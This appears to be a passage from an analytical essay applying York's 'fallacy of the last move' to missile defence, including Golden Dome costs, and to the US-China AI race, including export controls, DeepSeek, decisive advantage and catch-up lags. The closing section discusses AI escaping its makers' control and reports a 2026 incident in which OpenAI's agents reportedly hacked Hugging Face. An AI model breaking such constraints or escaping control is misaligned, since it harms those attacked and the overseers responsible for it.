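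The day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But only weeks earlier, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads by roughly two thirds, and no immediate race in numbers followed the withdrawal.

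Russia reacted later, through the kinds of weapons it built. In March 2018 Putin presented a heavy missile that could approach over the South Pole, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and Avangard, a gliding warhead that manoeuvres on its way to the target. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a rocket that first circled the globe, a route that could avoid defences facing north.

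Defenders of the withdrawal can fairly say that 44 interceptors posed no danger to Russia's deterrent, so Putin may have been using them as an excuse. But Soviet engineers began work on Avangard's forerunner in the 1980s in response to SDI, a shield the United States never built. York had argued in 1970 that planners prepare for the largest defence the other side might deploy, and Avangard is at least one example. A 2021 Carnegie Endowment paper concluded that homeland missile defence harms American security by making competition with rivals more expensive and nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis.

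### Golden Dome

In its defence act for fiscal 2017, Congress dropped the word "limited" from the missile defence policy. On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack on the United States, now called Golden Dome. In a letter asking for a cost estimate, Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the budget committee, called the plan a fundamental shift because it explicitly aimed to counter Russian and Chinese strategic forces.

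The Pentagon expects to spend about $185 billion on Golden Dome but has not published what it intends to build, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) priced its own design that would meet the order's aims. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the total at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that $743 billion of that would go on 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, which could engage up to ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time.

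Those figures allow a rough version of Nitze's test. The design has 780 satellites for each missile in a salvo of ten. At $22 million each, those 780 satellites cost about $17 billion, and they last only five years. Unless the defender finds a cheaper way to expand, a rival could cancel that spending by adding one missile to the salvo, and no ICBM costs close to $17 billion. The estimate is crude, because the same satellites would also engage hypersonic gliders and could meet a separate attack from another part of the world. But it would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred for the two costs to be nearly equal.

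Defending against a faster-burning missile takes more interceptors. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that estimates hundreds of interceptors are needed for an older missile and at least 1,600 for a modern solid-fuelled one. Cheaper rockets, one of the Heritage Foundation's hopes in 1985, may not help enough. Analysts quoted in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) found that most of the expense is in the interceptors.

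General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects outside cost estimates, saying they rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. He hopes that directed-energy weapons, artificial intelligence and better data processing will lower the cost of each interception. The CBO acknowledged that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system or paying for parts of it from other budgets.

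Golden Dome's political position was weak in late 2026. At a Senate hearing on 29 September, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The programme had received $24.4 billion the year before through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending on its own, and almost all of the $17.5 billion requested for the next year depended on it too. In November a Republican-led committee cut the request sharply in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, replied that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).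 The Space Force has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for space-based interceptors and expects to start adding them to the system in 2028.

The stated aim may also be shrinking, much as SDI's did. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against small hostile states and against a strike meant to kill national leaders. Golden Dome's defenders have a stronger case for this narrower aim. North Korea has few missiles and little money to add more, so a shield that fails Nitze's test against Russia could still be worth building against North Korea. The CBO thought its own design could engage everything such a country launched, though it might not destroy it all. It also thought a full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system.

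However, Russian and Chinese planners will count the same interceptors. York made a similar point about the 1960s defence against China. The CBO called the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary thinks the shield is and how the adversary responds.

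## The competition to build advanced AI

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it would lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. At the end of 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a language model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips so that it could keep selling to China under the first version of the controls.

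Ann Finkbeiner, the science writer who tried to trace York's phrase, tells this story on The Last Word on Nothing as an example of the fallacy of the last move. The United States limits Chinese access to good chips, and the Chinese "do without and write fancier programs". Other critics of the export controls make a similar argument without using York's phrase. Ten months before DeepSeek's model came out, the Stimson Center warned in *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) that the controls gave China a reason to develop its own technology. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, compare the controls with those the West used in the Cold War, which failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union.

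### What the $5.6 million paid for

Finkbeiner puts the cost of DeepSeek's model at $5.6 million and that of a Meta model at $60 million. The first figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It is a notional rent for the chips during the final training run:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek says this excludes its earlier research and its experiments with different designs and data. The figure therefore doesn't measure what DeepSeek spent to become able to train such a model.

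But the comparison with Meta is fairer than it looks. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, so Finkbeiner's two figures probably both measure the cost of chip time. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta.

Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time, about eleven times as many. DeepSeek also wrote software that let its chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which made their slow connections matter less. Nvidia had slowed those connections to satisfy the controls, so the software was a countermeasure in York's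 sense.

The reported chip time is plausible, though some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to DeepSeek's design and predicts 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

Finkbeiner overstates DeepSeek's performance when she writes that it works as well as its American rivals or better. DeepSeek rated its model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then two of the leading American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a broader index, on which the model only matched one that Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier.

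### Slowing a rival without stopping it

An export control that fails to stop a rival may still slow it down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of the controls as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time. Officials with that aim expect China to respond eventually and are betting that it will take a long time. Officials commit the fallacy of the last move only if they expect no response or have no good reason to think it will be slow.

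There are signs that the chip export controls slow China down. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI). The controls explain only part of that difference, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because it was short of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

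Chatham House expects that export controls will largely fail even to delay China if the United States relies on them alone, because smugglers get around them and AI progress depends less on hardware than policymakers assume. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, accepts that the controls slowed China but thinks they also pushed Chinese companies into building a separate industry that Western governments cannot influence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) replies that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance began before the controls and is not a response to them.

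The dispute over export controls on China repeats the Cold War argument over whether Soviet planners would have built their missiles regardless of what the United States did. If the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is right, China would have done most of what it did without the controls, and any delay they caused had little downside. The Stimson Center's prediction that China would develop its own technology doesn't settle the dispute, because FDD would have predicted the same thing.

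### An advantage that would end the race

A few years' delay matters far more if someone wins the race in that time. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, people in American policy circles came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. On that view, the controls only have to hold until the United States wins.

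The most serious reason to think York's warning might not apply to AI is that he assumed a rival survives each move and can answer it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible exception, a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defined this as a lead sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", according to a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis. If such a lead is possible, so is a last move, because no rival could make another.

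*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might produce a last move. It would speed up all military research at once. It might find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or provide the perfect missile defence that SDI never came close to achieving. A state that could do these things would no longer have to fear its rival's deterrent.

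Advocates of racing say openly that this is the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay *Situational Awareness* predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should use AI "to achieve robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that support them. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

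The weakest part of the advocates' case is their usual claim that China will race whatever the United States does. If that is true, American restraint would let China win. But Mateusz reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American crash programme might prompt China to do so.

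### Why a rival might not wait

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that those assumptions make it self-defeating. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and governments know this, then China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would have good reason to attack the data centres while it still could, with cyberattacks or perhaps a limited conventional strike. It might prefer to steal the results, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. Better security would make theft harder, which would give China more reason to attack.

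The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and researchers involved would make that difficult. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

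Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could still persuade itself to race. In their example, American officials are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10 percent chance that they would lose control of it. They think that if they stop, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They go ahead because stopping seems riskier.

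Officials who rely on that calculation alone make the mistake York described, because it leaves out what China might do in response. Let *a* be the chance that going ahead provokes a war, and suppose the officials consider a war just as bad as the other two outcomes. Their chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.9(1 − *a*) if they go ahead and 0.8 if they stop, so stopping is better if *a* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

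Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. An advocate of racing who thinks the winner could control superintelligence and use it well would raise the payoff for racing alone from 2 to more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

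Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to threaten sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would spy on each other's projects, corrupt their training data, or attack the cooling and power supplies of their data centres, with missiles as a last resort. A data centre above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. The three make the same complaint as York when they object that a Manhattan Project for AI "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". Hendrycks's colleagues, Schmidt and Wang, had earlier urged the United States to move fast to avoid losing to China.

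Rivals can answer the threat of sabotage too, by burying, scattering or hiding their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and propose an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 ABM Treaty. Rendall and colleagues doubt that rivals would believe the threat. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely once a rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then it may be too late for sabotage to work.

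Mateusz questions whether the advantage would be decisive. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Those wars are an imperfect comparison, because an AI that could disarm a rival's nuclear forces would be a new kind of advantage. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect those forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, the winner would be stronger but would still face a badly frightened rival with nuclear weapons. Mateusz warns that the two countries could end up in a more dangerous standoff than they are in now.

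### How long leads last

Most of the public evidence on how quickly rivals catch up concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, while the best American models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag is the time since that date. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag shrinks with each new open model and then grows by a day every day until the next one, a pattern that the newsletter Interconnects AI calls "perpetual catch-up".

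Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for any military advantage. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for published questions, so the public tests may make open models look better than they are.

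Even a ten-month lead is short by Cold War standards. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs five years after the United States did. But a lead's importance also depends on how much the leader can do with it, and that may be changing.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured a speed-up of 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research. The speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models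 from all developers.

When AI speeds up AI research, a lead can widen even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI starts helping with research, and its pace then doubles. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace. The gap in ability has doubled, although the lag is still three months. At ten times the old pace, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

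The lag itself also grows if the follower cannot speed up in the same way, perhaps because it has too few chips to run many AI researchers. In the example with a doubled pace, a follower stuck at the old pace would be seven and a half months behind after a year. Chip controls might therefore matter more in the future than they did when DeepSeek trained its model. But a follower that steals the leader's model also gets the faster pace.

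The measured lags cover only models that companies have released. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and a Chinese company releases its own after one month, the true lag is three months longer than the public one. A company whose best model speeds up its research also has a reason to keep that model to itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether one company is extending its lead. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it knows to catch up.

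### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

An ABM interceptor is useful only against missiles, but companies can sell AI to almost anyone. A country that builds a better model keeps much of the economic benefit even if its rival builds one just as good. In the worked example, the rival's response wiped out the whole gain, but with AI it usually won't. Building may therefore be worthwhile even for someone who fully expects a rival to respond.

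Commerce also makes restraint harder to verify. By METR's estimate, a company with ordinary customers is now speeding up its own research with AI, which seems to cast doubt on Katzke and Futerman's view that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI business. Commerce also spreads the technology. Moonshot gives away its models' weights partly so that other companies will run the models on their own chips. Cold War missile designers had no reason to do anything similar.

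The contest is also between companies. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it scored 55 on an index where Anthropic's best model had 58 and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. An American company has to worry about other American companies as much as about Chinese ones, and export controls do not limit competition between American companies. Nixon and Brezhnev could limit their interceptors because their governments owned them. A president who wanted to limit AI would first have to restrict private companies by law.

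Finkbeiner admits in a footnote that China seems more interested in AI for manufacturing and the United States in AI for consumers, and that the two might settle into separate niches. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest is not a race and would not be worth running if it were.

The most important difference is that an AI system could escape its makers' control. The weapons York worried about made their builders less safe because rivals responded to them, but a superintelligence that escaped would endanger the country that built it even if no rival responded. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them, citing an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time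 to develop methods of control.

Both governments can know this and race anyway. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would not go ahead if the chance was more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that limit with the risk officials might accept in an AI race, which they fear could be ten percent or more.
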